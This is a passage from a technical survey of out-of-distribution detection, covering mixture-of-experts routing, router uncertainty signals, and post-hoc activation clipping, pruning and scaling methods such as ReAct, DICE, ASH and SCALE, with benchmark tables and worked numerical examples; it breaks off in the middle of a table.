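The harm from a wrong routing choice depends on how good the substitute experts are. Teng and colleagues argue that ordinary training leaves them weak, because experts outside the top few receive less useful training for the inputs in question. Balancing traffic does not fix this, since an expert can process many tokens and still be poor at a particular kind. When they replaced each token's highest-ranked experts with middle-ranked ones in a model with 746 million parameters, the loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25. The typical probability given to the correct next token therefore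 fell from about 1 in 24 to about 1 in 1,400. The substitute experts gave wrong answers to the unfamiliar tokens rather than responding weakly.

Their remedy estimates how much of the loss passes through each expert and gives more weight to experts with high losses during training. It reduced the loss under forced misrouting only slightly, to 7.07. On 4.2 million tokens from six families of benchmarks absent from training, the average loss was 3.157 with this method, compared with 3.151 for the standard model. The gap between the best and worst experts narrowed by 7%, so the method made the experts more uniform on OOD text without making the model better at it. In a larger model, the same training raised the average score on ordinary benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7%.

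Nguyen and colleagues examine a different benefit of sparse routing, which is how accurately training can recover the individual experts. When several experts contribute to one output, errors in one can cancel errors in another, and similar experts are especially hard to tell apart. If Δ is the smallest average difference between any two experts and K of them are active at once, the bound on the error contains the factor

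Δ^−(2K − 2)

With four experts and Δ = 0.1, the factor is 1,000,000 when all four are active, 100 when two are, and 1 when only one is. These are upper limits on the error, and Nguyen and colleagues have not shown that real errors grow this fast.

Nguyen and colleagues draw all inputs from a fixed box and measure the error only over that box, so their result covers only familiar inputs. Sparse routing can therefore help a model learn its experts well without controlling how they respond to unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee is also weaker in regions that the router rarely assigns to an expert.

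### Router uncertainty as a warning signal

If a router must send every input to some expert, its gate weights may still indicate that an input is unusual. The simplest signal is gate entropy, −Σ gᵢ log gᵢ over all the experts, which is high when the weights are nearly equal. The two tokens in the four-expert example have entropies of 0.60 and 1.38, out of a maximum of 1.39.

Li and Wicker tested this signal and several alternatives on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Granite-MoE on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, which served as the in-distribution data. The near-OOD data were two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and the far-OOD data were medical questions from MedMCQA and law questions from MMLU.

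One of Li and Wicker's methods replaces the router's fixed logits with a bell-shaped distribution. For each token, a small added network predicts how much the logits could vary and how they vary together. The router averages the routing weights from 35 random draws before choosing experts, and the sum of the predicted variances is the OOD signal. Another method learns a temperature for each token and divides the logits by it. A temperature of 10 would turn the familiar token's logits from (3, 1, 0, −1) into (0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1) and make the routing weights nearly equal. For both methods, they changed only ten layers and kept the original weights frozen.

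The table gives AUROC in per cent for Granite-MoE.

| Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the original router | 61.2 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 65.2 |
| Sum of predicted variances | 60.9 | 70.9 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 74.9 |
| Entropy after the learned temperature | 62.1 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.4 | 74.3 |
| Learned temperature alone | 50.2 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 50.9 |

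The two best signals helped most with medicine and law and hardly at all with ARC-Easy. Results were similar for two other models. The variance signal raised the average from 67.7% to 77.3% for Qwen-MoE and from 63.7% to 73.3% for DeepSeek-MoE.

The evidence is weak for Li and Wicker's claim that the variance signal succeeds because it captures correlations between experts. A sum of variances leaves out the covariances, and a version of the router that ignored correlations reached 73.7% on Granite-MoE, close to the full version's 74.9%.

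These comparisons include only router signals, with no AUROC for the confidence of the final answer or for an energy score, so it is unclear whether router signals detect unfamiliar questions better than output signals do. Unlike most OOD images, each unfamiliar question has a correct answer among its options. A detector that rejects every law question would therefore also reject those the model can answer.

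The new routers do not reject inputs either. Li and Wicker's temperature method treats every expert as equally suitable unless there is strong evidence otherwise, so uncertainty makes the choice of experts more random but does not change how many are used. On familiar OpenBookQA questions, the variance method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25.2 to 1.5 percentage points, with almost no change in accuracy. But it lowered accuracy on MedMCQA from 55.0% to 49.4% when the researchers trained and tested on that dataset.

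### Inhibition before the router

In *Neural Inhibition Improves Dynamic Routing and Mixture of Experts*, Zou and Zhang (2025) applied inhibition to the signals the router receives. They multiplied each of these signals, z, by a learned gate between 0 and 1:

z* = z × σ(G(x))

Here σ is the sigmoid function and G is a small trained network. A signal of 4 becomes 0.4 if its gate is 0.1 and 3.6 if its gate is 0.9. The "global" version also computes the gate from earlier and later layers, using the later layers' activations on the previous batch of examples.

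Suppressing features that different kinds of input share is meant to let the router tell the kinds apart. Zou and Zhang tested this on 120,000 small images, half showing handwritten digits and half showing several squares. The task was to name the digit or count the squares. Each mixture-of-experts model had five experts and used three per image, while the baseline was a small convolutional network without experts.

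| Model | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 81.4 | 1.7 |
| MoE | 92.3 | 5.6 |
| MoE with 75% random dropout | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| MoE with a one-layer gate | 95.5 | 0.7 |
| MoE with global inhibition | 96.7 | 0.3 |

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, achieved most of the improvement without learned inhibition, although its rate needed tuning. Plain MoE varied so much between runs that its average may reflect one or two bad runs. An analysis of the trained gates fits the intended mechanism better, since the gates suppressed features common to digits and squares more strongly than features that distinguished the two.

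Zou and Zhang also report lower losses in a small language model, for example 0.00000331 instead of 0.00000368. Even good language models ordinarily have far larger losses per word, so it is hard to judge what the improvement means.

Every test image belonged to one of the two trained kinds, so the results don't show how the learned gate would respond to something else, such as a photograph of a truck. Even if the gate suppressed all the signals, the router would still have to pick three experts, so inhibition at this point can change which experts respond but can't stop them from responding.

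### Adversarial training of expert layers

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) put expert layers into ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and trained the networks on CIFAR-100. Depending on the design, each expert was either a complete residual block (a group of convolutional layers with a connection that bypasses them) or a single convolutional layer. They trained some networks on clean images and others on images altered by a seven-step PGD attack, then tested them with a 20-step PGD attack and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

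Expert layers improved accuracy on attacked images, without reducing accuracy on clean ones, when the networks were trained adversarially. They gave little or no protection with ordinary training, so sparse routing alone does not explain the benefit. Replacing whole blocks with experts worked more consistently than replacing single layers, and replacing one block near the end of the network worked better than replacing two. The best networks used two experts per image and a balancing loss that rewards distributing images evenly across experts.

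The more common balancing loss, of the kind Teng and colleagues describe, failed to spread images evenly across the experts in these networks, and most images went to a few experts. Pavlitska and colleagues then switched off the router and sent every image to one fixed expert. In networks with 4 and 16 experts, some single experts classified about 25% of attacked images correctly, and the best exceeded the ordinary adversarially trained network by up to 7.5 percentage points. They also outperformed the complete MoE model. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these experts got more adversarial training because they received most of the images.

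On clean images, the router usually did better than any fixed expert trained in this way. Under attack, it often failed to choose the most robust expert. An attack on the complete model can exploit the router as well as the experts, which may account for part of the difference. The experiments used standard attacks rather than adaptive ones designed around the router, and they measured accuracy only on known classes.

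### What a router would need to suppress a response

One option is a null expert, which always outputs zero and has its own logit. If the four-expert layer gains a null expert with a constant logit of 2, the router selects the first expert and the null expert for the familiar token, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. For the unfamiliar token, the null expert receives 0.86 and the first expert 0.14.

The other option is to weight each expert independently. With the rule max(0, hᵢ − 0.5), the familiar token's weights are (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the unfamiliar token's weights are all zero. Li and Wicker, Teng and colleagues, Pavlitska and colleagues, and Zou and Zhang all kept a fixed number of ordinary experts active in their experiments, so their results do not show whether either option would limit responses to OOD inputs.

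Training is one likely obstacle. A network trained only on familiar data learns to use a null expert for tokens that need little processing, which doesn't teach it to recognise unfamiliar ones. A balancing loss that counted the null expert would also push a fixed share of ordinary tokens towards it. The designer would probably need to train the network on outlier examples, or use a logit that depends on the distance from stored examples.

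Whether the router selects the null expert also depends on the token's size. If the unfamiliar token in the example were 30 times as large, its logits would be (6, 3, 0, −3), and the null expert would no longer be among the top two. A null logit that grew with the square of the features, like that of Rashid and colleagues' extra class, would eventually exceed the other logits as the token grew.

An expert layer that outputs zero would not stop the model from producing an answer. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the token's existing representation, so a zero output leaves that representation unchanged. Any shared experts would still process the token, and the final softmax would still produce an answer. To reject the input, the system would need a separate rule, such as a threshold on the null expert's weight.

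## Benchmark experiments that clip, prune or rescale a trained network's activations

Researchers can also change a trained network's responses without retraining it, by altering the activations or weights just before it computes its class scores. Four such methods appeared between 2021 and 2023, and newer studies still use them as baselines. ReAct clips large activations, DICE removes weak connections, ASH prunes small activations, and SCALE multiplies all activations by a factor computed from the input. In the original experiments, each method separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the unaltered network's energy score did. But the rules partly contradict one another, and SCALE strengthens the activations for every input instead of inhibiting them.

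### One example for clipping, pruning and scaling

Suppose the penultimate layer has six units. A familiar image produces the activations (3, 2.5, 2, 2, 1.5, 1), and an unfamiliar one produces (7, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0). One class has a weight of 1 for every unit and a bias of 0, and all the other classes have much lower logits. The energy score is almost equal to that class's logit, which is the sum of the activations. The activations sum to 12 for both images, so no threshold on the energy score can separate them.

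The familiar image activates the units more evenly. Its two largest activations sum to 5.5, compared with 10 for the unfamiliar image. The ratio r, the total activation divided by the sum of the largest activations, is therefore 12 / 5.5 = 2.18 for the familiar image and 12 / 10 = 1.2 for the unfamiliar one. The scaling factors, exp(r), are about 8.9 and 3.3.

| Rule | Familiar logit | Unfamiliar logit |
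|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 12 |
| Clip at 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Keep the top two | 5.5 | 10 |
| Keep the top two and set each to half the original total | 12 | 12 |
| Keep the top two and multiply them by exp(r) | 48.7 | 33.2 |
| Keep everything and multiply it by exp(r) | 106.3 | 39.8 |

Clipping lowers only the unfamiliar image's logit. Pruning alone gives the unfamiliar image the higher logit, because it keeps the largest activations and removes the rest. Scaling reverses this order, and the gap between the logits is widest without pruning. These results depend on unfamiliar inputs concentrating their activation in a few units. If familiar inputs did so instead, each rule's effects on the two images would be swapped.

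### Clipping the largest activations

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) examined the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average activation was nearly the same across units for familiar images, but varied much more for unfamiliar photographs from iNaturalist, where a few units had very high averages. These units can raise a logit enough to make the network overconfident.

ReAct replaces each activation x with min(x, c), where c is a percentile of the network's activations on in-distribution data. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise and no real out-of-distribution photographs, then calculated the energy score from the clipped activations.

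The table gives their results for ImageNet, averaged over four OOD datasets: iNaturalist, the scene datasets SUN and Places, and Textures. ID accuracy is measured with the clipped network. All values except the ceiling are percentages.

| Percentile | Ceiling c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | None | 58.4 | 86.2 | 75.1 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6 | 90.5 | 75.1 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4 | 92.4 | 74.8 |
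| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4 | 93.0 | 73.8 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5 | 89.5 | 71.9 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.7 | 57.6 | 1.2 |

A moderate ceiling nearly halved FPR95, but a ceiling at the 65th percentile made detection worse than no clipping. With the ceiling at the 10th percentile, most activations equal the ceiling, so the final layer's outputs barely differ between images.

The improvement also varied by OOD dataset. FPR95 fell from 55.7% to 20.4% on iNaturalist but only from 53.7% to 47.3% on Textures. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 35.6% to 32.9%.

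### Why clipping should affect unfamiliar inputs more

Sun and colleagues explain ReAct with a statistical model. Activations for familiar inputs follow a bell curve with a single centre and spread, with negative values set to zero. For unfamiliar inputs, each unit has its own centre, and a few centres are much higher than the rest. Pooling the units gives a wider curve with a longer right tail.

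A number ε describes the asymmetry of this curve. It is zero for a symmetric curve and negative for a long right tail. Clipping at c lowers the average activation by

(1 − ε)² σ φ(k) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)(1 − Φ(k))

where k = (c − μ) / ((1 − ε)σ), φ is the height of the standard bell curve at k, and Φ is the area to the left of k.

With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, clipping reduces activations by 0.04 on average when σ = 0.5 and the curve is symmetric, as for a familiar input. Doubling σ raises the average reduction to 0.20, and adding a longer right tail with ε = −0.4 raises it to 0.48. In this model, clipping affects unfamiliar inputs more because their activations are both more spread out and asymmetric.

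A larger drop in activation can produce a smaller drop in the logits, because some weights are negative. The proof therefore assumes that the weights for each class sum to a positive number. Sun and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every weight can ensure this without changing the softmax probabilities. But adding 0.1 to every weight, for example, raises every logit, and therefore the energy score, by 0.1 times the total activation. They say that the condition is sufficient but not necessary and that their main experiments did not require it, so the proof does not fully explain those results.

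They also propose batch normalisation as a cause of the abnormal activations. It subtracts a unit's average over the training data and divides by its spread. If a unit's training values average 2 with a spread of 0.5, a raw value of 5 becomes 6. An unfamiliar image can therefore produce an extreme activation because its raw values differ from those in training.

To test this, Sun and colleagues normalised batches of OOD images using means and variances computed from those same images. The unusual pattern disappeared, and AUROC averaged 97.1%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct. This is not a practical detector, because it requires knowing beforehand that the whole batch is OOD.

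Batch normalisation cannot be the only cause of irregular activations on OOD images, because networks trained with group or weight normalisation had them too. Clipping also lowered these networks' FPR95, from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalisation and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalisation.

### A separate range for each unit

ReAct caps every unit's activation at the same value, although normal activations differ between units. With a cap of 1, a unit that normally outputs 0.1 can reach ten times its usual value, while one that normally outputs 1.5 is clipped even on familiar images.

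Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, describe two earlier methods, BATS and LAPS, that give each unit a "typical set", a range around its average on the training data. Like RAS, these methods are only partly inhibitory, because they lower activations above the range to its upper limit but raise those below it to its lower limit.

According to Gao and colleagues, these ranges are inaccurate because they assume a symmetric bell curve, while many units have skewed activations. Their method, TSRE, uses the following range for unit k:

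from μₖ − λₖσₖ − Sₖ to μₖ + λₖσₖ − Sₖ

Here μₖ is the unit's average, σₖ its spread and Sₖ its skewness, which is positive when the curve has a long right tail. With an average of 1, a spread of 0.5 and λₖ = 2, the range without the correction is 0 to 2. A skewness of 0.3 lowers both limits by 0.3, giving a range of −0.3 to 1.7.

The width λₖ is larger for units that are strongly active on average across the classes, and it also depends on how well each unit distinguishes the classes. Gao and colleagues report that TSRE outperformed existing methods on ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100.

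Two parts of the published formulas are hard to justify. Skewness does not depend on the scale of the activations, so multiplying them all by ten would make the range ten times as wide but leave the shift at 0.3. The measure of how well a unit distinguishes classes includes the cosine similarity between two classes' average activations on that unit. This similarity is always 1 for single positive numbers, so it adds no information.

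### Keeping the connections that contribute most

*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) examines each unit's contribution to a class instead of its activation alone. The contribution is the activation multiplied by the weight that connects the unit to the class. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, only some units contributed much to the "airplane" logit when the image showed an airplane. Photographs of house numbers also activated many other units, by amounts that varied from image to image. Summing these contributions makes the logit noisy.

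DICE calculates the average contribution of each final-layer weight over the training data. It then keeps the weights with the largest averages, sets the rest to zero and computes the energy score. For ImageNet, Sun and Li kept 30% of the final layer's 2,048 × 1,000 weights, or about 614,000.

In the six-unit example, suppose the familiar activations are the training averages and DICE keeps the first four connections. The familiar logit then falls from 12 to 9.5. DICE can remove unusual activity only from units that usually matter little to the logit. If the unfamiliar activations are (1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 7), DICE removes the 7 and the logit falls from 12 to 5. If they are in the original order, (7, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0), it removes nothing, so the logit stays at 12 and the unfamiliar image scores higher than the familiar one.

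Sun and Li support the method with a result about variance. If the units' contributions to a logit vary independently, the logit's variance is the sum of the variances of those contributions, so removing a set of units reduces it by the variance they contributed.

Suppose an OOD image's logit is the sum of ten uncorrelated contributions, four with a variance of 1 and six with a variance of 4. Keeping only the first four reduces the logit's variance from 28 to 4 and its standard deviation from 5.3 to 2. If the OOD logits follow a bell curve with an average of 5, and the average stays the same, the share above a threshold of 10 falls from 17% to 0.6%.

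This result holds whichever units are removed, so it cannot explain why DICE's choice works. When Sun and Li dropped the same share of ImageNet weights at random, FPR95 rose from 58.4% for the complete network to 76.3%. Removing the weights closest to zero instead reduced it to 52.8%, and DICE reduced it to 34.8%. On CIFAR-100, a version that kept the least important contributions accepted 99.7% of OOD images. A method must therefore preserve the signal from familiar images while reducing the noise. DICE increased the average gap between the largest ID and OOD logits on CIFAR-100 from 6.7 to between 7.3 and 8.0, depending on how many weights were removed.

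DICE and ReAct address different problems, and combining them gave an FPR95 of 27.3% on ImageNet, better than either achieved alone. DICE did better than ReAct on Textures (31.7% against 47.3%) but worse on the other three collections.

### Training a network to spread its contributions

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree that a few connections dominate most predictions, but consider this a weakness because an unfamiliar image that happens to activate the right units can produce a high logit. DICE fails in this way in the example above.

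Their method, SPCP, limits every contribution to a ceiling during training:

contribution = min(weight × activation, λ)

The ceiling λ follows a running average of a high percentile of the contributions in each training batch. No single connection's contribution can exceed the ceiling, so the network has to learn to use more connections. The same ceiling applies when the trained network processes new images.

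Unlike ReAct, SPCP can limit a unit's effect on one class without changing its effect on another. If a unit has an activation of 3 and weights of 2 and 0.5 for two classes, its contributions are 6 and 1.5. SPCP with a ceiling of 4 reduces the first contribution to 4 and leaves the second unchanged. ReAct with the same ceiling would change neither, because it clips the activation, which is only 3.

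Xu and Yang trained ResNet-18 networks with and without the ceiling and used the energy score for both. The table gives AUROC in per cent, as near-OOD / far-OOD.

| ID data | Ordinary training | SPCP | ID accuracy, ordinary | ID accuracy, SPCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 / 91.2 | 91.6 / 94.6 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 81.3 / 82.2 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 82.5 / 91.5 | 86.4 | 86.6 |

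The method helped considerably on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference to near-OOD detection on the two larger sets. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, the ceiling helped only when the weights could adapt to it during training. Near-OOD AUROC fell from 80.9% to 79.5% when the ceiling was added after ordinary training, but rose to 81.1% when it was used only during training and to 81.3% when it was used at both stages.

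It is unclear whether a detector should rely on dominant connections or limit them. DICE, which relies on them, reduced FPR95 from 26.6% to 20.8% with CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-101. But in the benchmark results that Xu and Yang list for ResNet-18, whose layers are less densely connected, DICE had a near-OOD AUROC of 78.3%, compared with 87.6% for the plain energy score.

### Pruning small activations

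ASH (activation shaping) sets the smallest activations for each image to zero. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) argued that large networks produce far more detail than they need for classification. They therefore expected that removing most of a network's activations would have little effect on accuracy and might improve OOD detection.

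They tested three treatments of the activations that survive pruning:

- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that their sum equals the total before pruning.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r).

The table compares these versions with the earlier methods. The ImageNet results, again from a ResNet-50, are averages over the four OOD datasets that Sun and colleagues used for ReAct. The CIFAR results, from a DenseNet-101, are averages over six OOD datasets. All values are percentages.

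| Method | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no change | 58.4 | 86.2 | 26.6 | 68.5 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 93.0 | 26.5 | 62.3 |
| DICE | 34.8 | 90.8 | 20.8 | 49.7 |
| ASH-P | 50.3 | 89.0 | 23.5 | 64.5 |
| ASH-B | 22.7 | 95.1 | 20.2 | 48.7 |
| ASH-S | 22.8 | 95.1 | 15.1 | 41.4 |

ASH-B and ASH-S had the best averages on ImageNet at the time, but they were not best on every dataset. On Textures, ASH-S had an FPR95 of 11.9%, compared with 47.3% for ReAct. ReAct did better than ASH-S on the two scene datasets, with 24.2% against 28.0% on SUN and 33.9% against 39.8% on Places. On MobileNet, a smaller network, DICE combined with ReAct outperformed every version of ASH, with an average FPR95 of 31.6% against 35.7% for ASH-B.

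In the six-unit example, ASH-B leaves both images with two activations of 6 and a logit of 12, so the example does not show why the method works. The logits match because every unit has the same weight. In a real network, the weights differ, so the logit also depends on which units remain after pruning.

In a more extreme test, Djurisic and colleagues replaced each surviving activation with a random number between 0 and 10. With 65% of activations pruned, FPR95 still fell from 58.4% for the unaltered network to 45.4%. The random numbers remove information about how strongly each surviving unit responded, so most of the remaining signal must come from which units were strongest. ASH-B, which also keeps the total activation, had a much lower FPR95 of 22.7%.

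The threshold for pruning can come from the image itself or from the training data. Djurisic and colleagues got better results with a separate threshold for each image, so their method, ASH, needs no stored statistics from the training data.

Pruning also works best near the end of the network. When Djurisic and colleagues removed 90% of the activations in the first of ResNet-50's four blocks, AUROC fell to 59.5% and accuracy to 28.6%. In the third block, adding the scaling step to pruning reduced accuracy from 75% to 5%. Later blocks receive these altered activations as input but were not trained on them.

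### Scaling without pruning

Djurisic and colleagues had no explanation for why ASH worked, and invited others to find one. In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) concluded that ASH worked because of its scaling and that its pruning was harmful. Their method, SCALE, calculates the same ratio r as ASH-S but multiplies every activation, including the small ones, by exp(r).

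The factor has to vary between images, because the two images in the six-unit example would still have equal logits if they had the same factor. SCALE's designers expect familiar images to have more evenly spread activations and therefore a larger factor.

The theory uses the ratio μ/σ, where μ is the average of an image's activations and σ is their spread. In the example, both images have an average of 2, but the spread is 0.65 for the familiar image and 2.45 for the unfamiliar one. The ratio is therefore 3.1 for the familiar image and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one.

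Xu and colleagues assume that activations follow a bell curve with negative values set to zero. They prove that if μ/σ is higher for ID data, then for some range of percentiles, the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID data than for OOD data. The reasoning is simpler if we ignore the few values below zero. Let p be the pruned share of units, let t be the point on the standard bell curve with a share p to its left, and let φ(t) be the height of the curve there. The share of total activation in the remaining units is then approximately

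(1 − p) + (σ/μ) φ(t)

When p = 0.85, φ(t) is about 0.233. If μ/σ is 3 for a familiar image and 2 for an unfamiliar one, the largest 15% of units hold 22.8% of the familiar image's activation and 26.7% of the unfamiliar one's. Pruning therefore removes a larger share of the familiar image's response (77.2% against 73.3%), which brings the two energy scores closer together. The ratio r is the inverse of the remaining share, or 4.39 for the familiar image and 3.75 for the unfamiliar one. The exponential amplifies this small difference, giving factors of about 81 and 43.

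The result depends on μ/σ being higher for in-distribution inputs than for OOD inputs, which experiments can test. Xu and colleagues found that this was true for ImageNet images and their OOD images, though Guglielmo and Masana later examined cases in which it is false. The evidence for the bell curve is weaker. Xu and colleagues ran a statistical test of fit and took the average p-values, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, as verification because they exceed 0.05. But a p-value above 0.05 only means that the test did not reject the bell curve, and other shapes might fit as well or better.

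Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more activations without scaling the rest, but Djurisic and colleagues had found that pruning alone raised AUROC on ImageNet from 86.2% to 89.0%, with smaller gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two groups used different OOD datasets in their main ImageNet tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. The theory predicts that pruning is harmful only where familiar images have a higher μ/σ than OOD images.

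The following results, in per cent, are for a ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD v1.5 version of ImageNet-1K. They are not directly comparable with the averages in the ASH table because the OOD collections differ.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no change | 75.9 | 89.5 | 76.2 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 | 75.6 |
| ASH-S | 79.6 | 96.5 | 75.5 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 96.5 | 76.2 |

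Removing the pruning step improved near-OOD detection by 1.7 points but hardly changed far-OOD detection. With DenseNet-101, SCALE also had a lower FPR95 than ASH-S (12.6% versus 15.1% on CIFAR-10, and 39.0% versus 41.4% on CIFAR-100).

SCALE improves detection without weakening the response, because it amplifies the activations of all images but those of familiar images more.

Detection still depends on the percentile used to calculate r. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues found that detection improved up to the 85th percentile and declined beyond it. They suggest that r becomes unreliable at higher percentiles because it depends on too few units. At the 95th percentile, only about 100 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's penultimate layer remain for the calculation.

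### Using the scaling ratio in training

Xu and colleagues also used the ratio r to adjust the training of the final layer. Their method, ISH, trains an existing network for ten more epochs, or passes through the data. The network makes its predictions as usual, but ISH multiplies each image's activations by exp(r) when updating the final layer's weights, so images with evenly spread activations influence the weights more.

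With SCALE as the detector, ISH raised near-OOD AUROC from 81.4% to 84.0% and far-OOD AUROC from 96.5% to 96.8%. Ten more epochs of ordinary training raised near-OOD AUROC to 82.7%, so about half of ISH's near-OOD improvement came from training for longer. Ordinary training lowered far-OOD AUROC to 96.2%, so the far-OOD improvement came from ISH's weighting. Accuracy was 76.7% with ISH and 76.8% with ordinary training.

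### ID accuracy and what each method requires

As with ODIN, the original network can still label the images that the detector accepts, an option the ReAct and DICE papers both point out. This requires computing the final layer a second time, but the rest of the network runs only once.

ReAct and ASH reduce classification accuracy when the altered network is used for both detection and labelling. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 in each method's original experiments.

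| Method | Statistics needed from ID data | Setting to choose | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | A percentile of the activations | The percentile | 75.1% → 73.8% |
| DICE | The average contribution of each weight | The share of weights to drop | No change with the original final layer |
| ASH-S | None | The share of activations to prune | 76.1% → 75.0% |
| SCALE | None | The percentile used for r | 76.2% → 76.2% |

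Mixing these figures across papers overstates ReAct's disadvantage. Djurisic and colleagues say that ReAct lowers accuracy from 76.13% to 73.75%, a drop of 2.4 points. Measured from the starting accuracy of 75.08% in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the drop is 1.3 points.

How much accuracy ASH loses depends on how much it prunes. ASH-P and ASH-S were 76.0% accurate with 65% of activations removed, 75.0% with 90% removed and 65.0% with 99% removed. ASH-B was most accurate when it pruned 80% to 90% of activations. Pruning less hurts its accuracy because it gives all the remaining units the same value, which destroys information. With no pruning, it sets every unit to the image's average activation, so images differ only in that number.

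Xu and colleagues say that SCALE is guaranteed to preserve accuracy because multiplying all activations by the same positive number does not change the order of the logits. This is true only if the same constant is added to every class's weighted sum. Suppose the weighted sums for cat and dog are 1.0 and 0.9, and the constants are 0 and 0.2. The original logits are 1.0 and 1.1, so the prediction is "dog". If SCALE multiplies the activations by 8.9, the logits become 8.9 and 8.2, and the prediction changes to "cat". Such reversals must be rare or cancel out, since measured accuracy did not change.

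Unlike ODIN, the four methods process images without computing gradients. Each has a setting that someone must choose. ASH and SCALE don't need the training data, but the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol still uses OOD validation images to choose their settings.

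## Repeat tests on other architectures, and whether suppression is what helps

The original tests of ReAct, ASH and SCALE used convolutional networks with a ReLU before the final layer. On several newer networks without that ReLU, SCALE separates familiar from unfamiliar images less well than the plain energy score does, and ASH rates most unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. In tests that lowered and raised activations separately, both changes improved detection on average, mainly by making the scores less variable, so suppression explains only part of the benefit.

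### A check of SCALE's condition

SCALE's theory requires the average activation, divided by the spread of the activations, to be higher for familiar inputs than for OOD ones. Xu and colleagues confirmed this for ImageNet, but Guglielmo and Masana checked all four standard OpenOOD set-ups and found that the condition failed in three.

In the three failing set-ups, the largest units held a greater share of the total activation for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones at most of the percentile cut-offs tested. Suppose the share is 25% for a familiar image and 22% for an unfamiliar one. SCALE's ratio r is the inverse of the share, so it is 4.0 for the familiar image and 4.5 for the unfamiliar one. The scaling factors are then about 55 and 94, so SCALE wrongly boosts the unfamiliar image more. According to the theory, pruning should work better than scaling in such cases, because it removes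 more of the activation from the unfamiliar image (78%) than from the familiar one (75%).

### Results across architectures

Guglielmo and Masana then compared the rules on the four standard set-ups and on four more networks trained on ImageNet-1K. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are newer convolutional designs, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The table shows AUROC as a percentage, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD collections. ASH-P prunes without rescaling, and RAS is Guglielmo and Masana's own rule.

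| ID data and network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet-1K, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 84.3 | 63.2 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 83.8 |
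| ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-T | 69.4 | 77.9 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 60.1 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B | 59.4 | 80.9 | 16.9 | 26.9 | 65.2 | 84.9 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 68.6 | 81.5 |

SCALE raises AUROC from 84.0% to 90.4% on ResNet-50 but lowers it from 72.4% to 68.6% on ViT-B/16, where ASH-S lowers it to 22.7%. An AUROC of 22.7% means that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one about 77% of the time.

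SCALE's condition poorly predicts these results. Three of the four ResNet set-ups violate it, so at least two of CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K must violate it. Yet SCALE outperformed both the energy score and pruning alone on all three. Among the ResNet set-ups, SCALE worsened detection only on CIFAR-10. In the original experiments, however, ASH-S and SCALE both improved detection on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-101.

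Guglielmo and Masana say that RAS outperforms the other rules everywhere except on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50. This is true of their FPR95 results, but when measured by AUROC, RAS also does worse than ASH-S and SCALE on ImageNet-200 and worse than ReAct on EfficientNet-B0.

### What goes wrong with negative activations

With a ReLU before the final layer, SCALE's ratio r is at least 1. Without the ReLU, negative activations cancel positive ones, and the total activation can be near zero or negative. The following images each activate six units, and SCALE divides the total by the sum of the two largest activations.

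| Image | Activations | Total | Two largest | r | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
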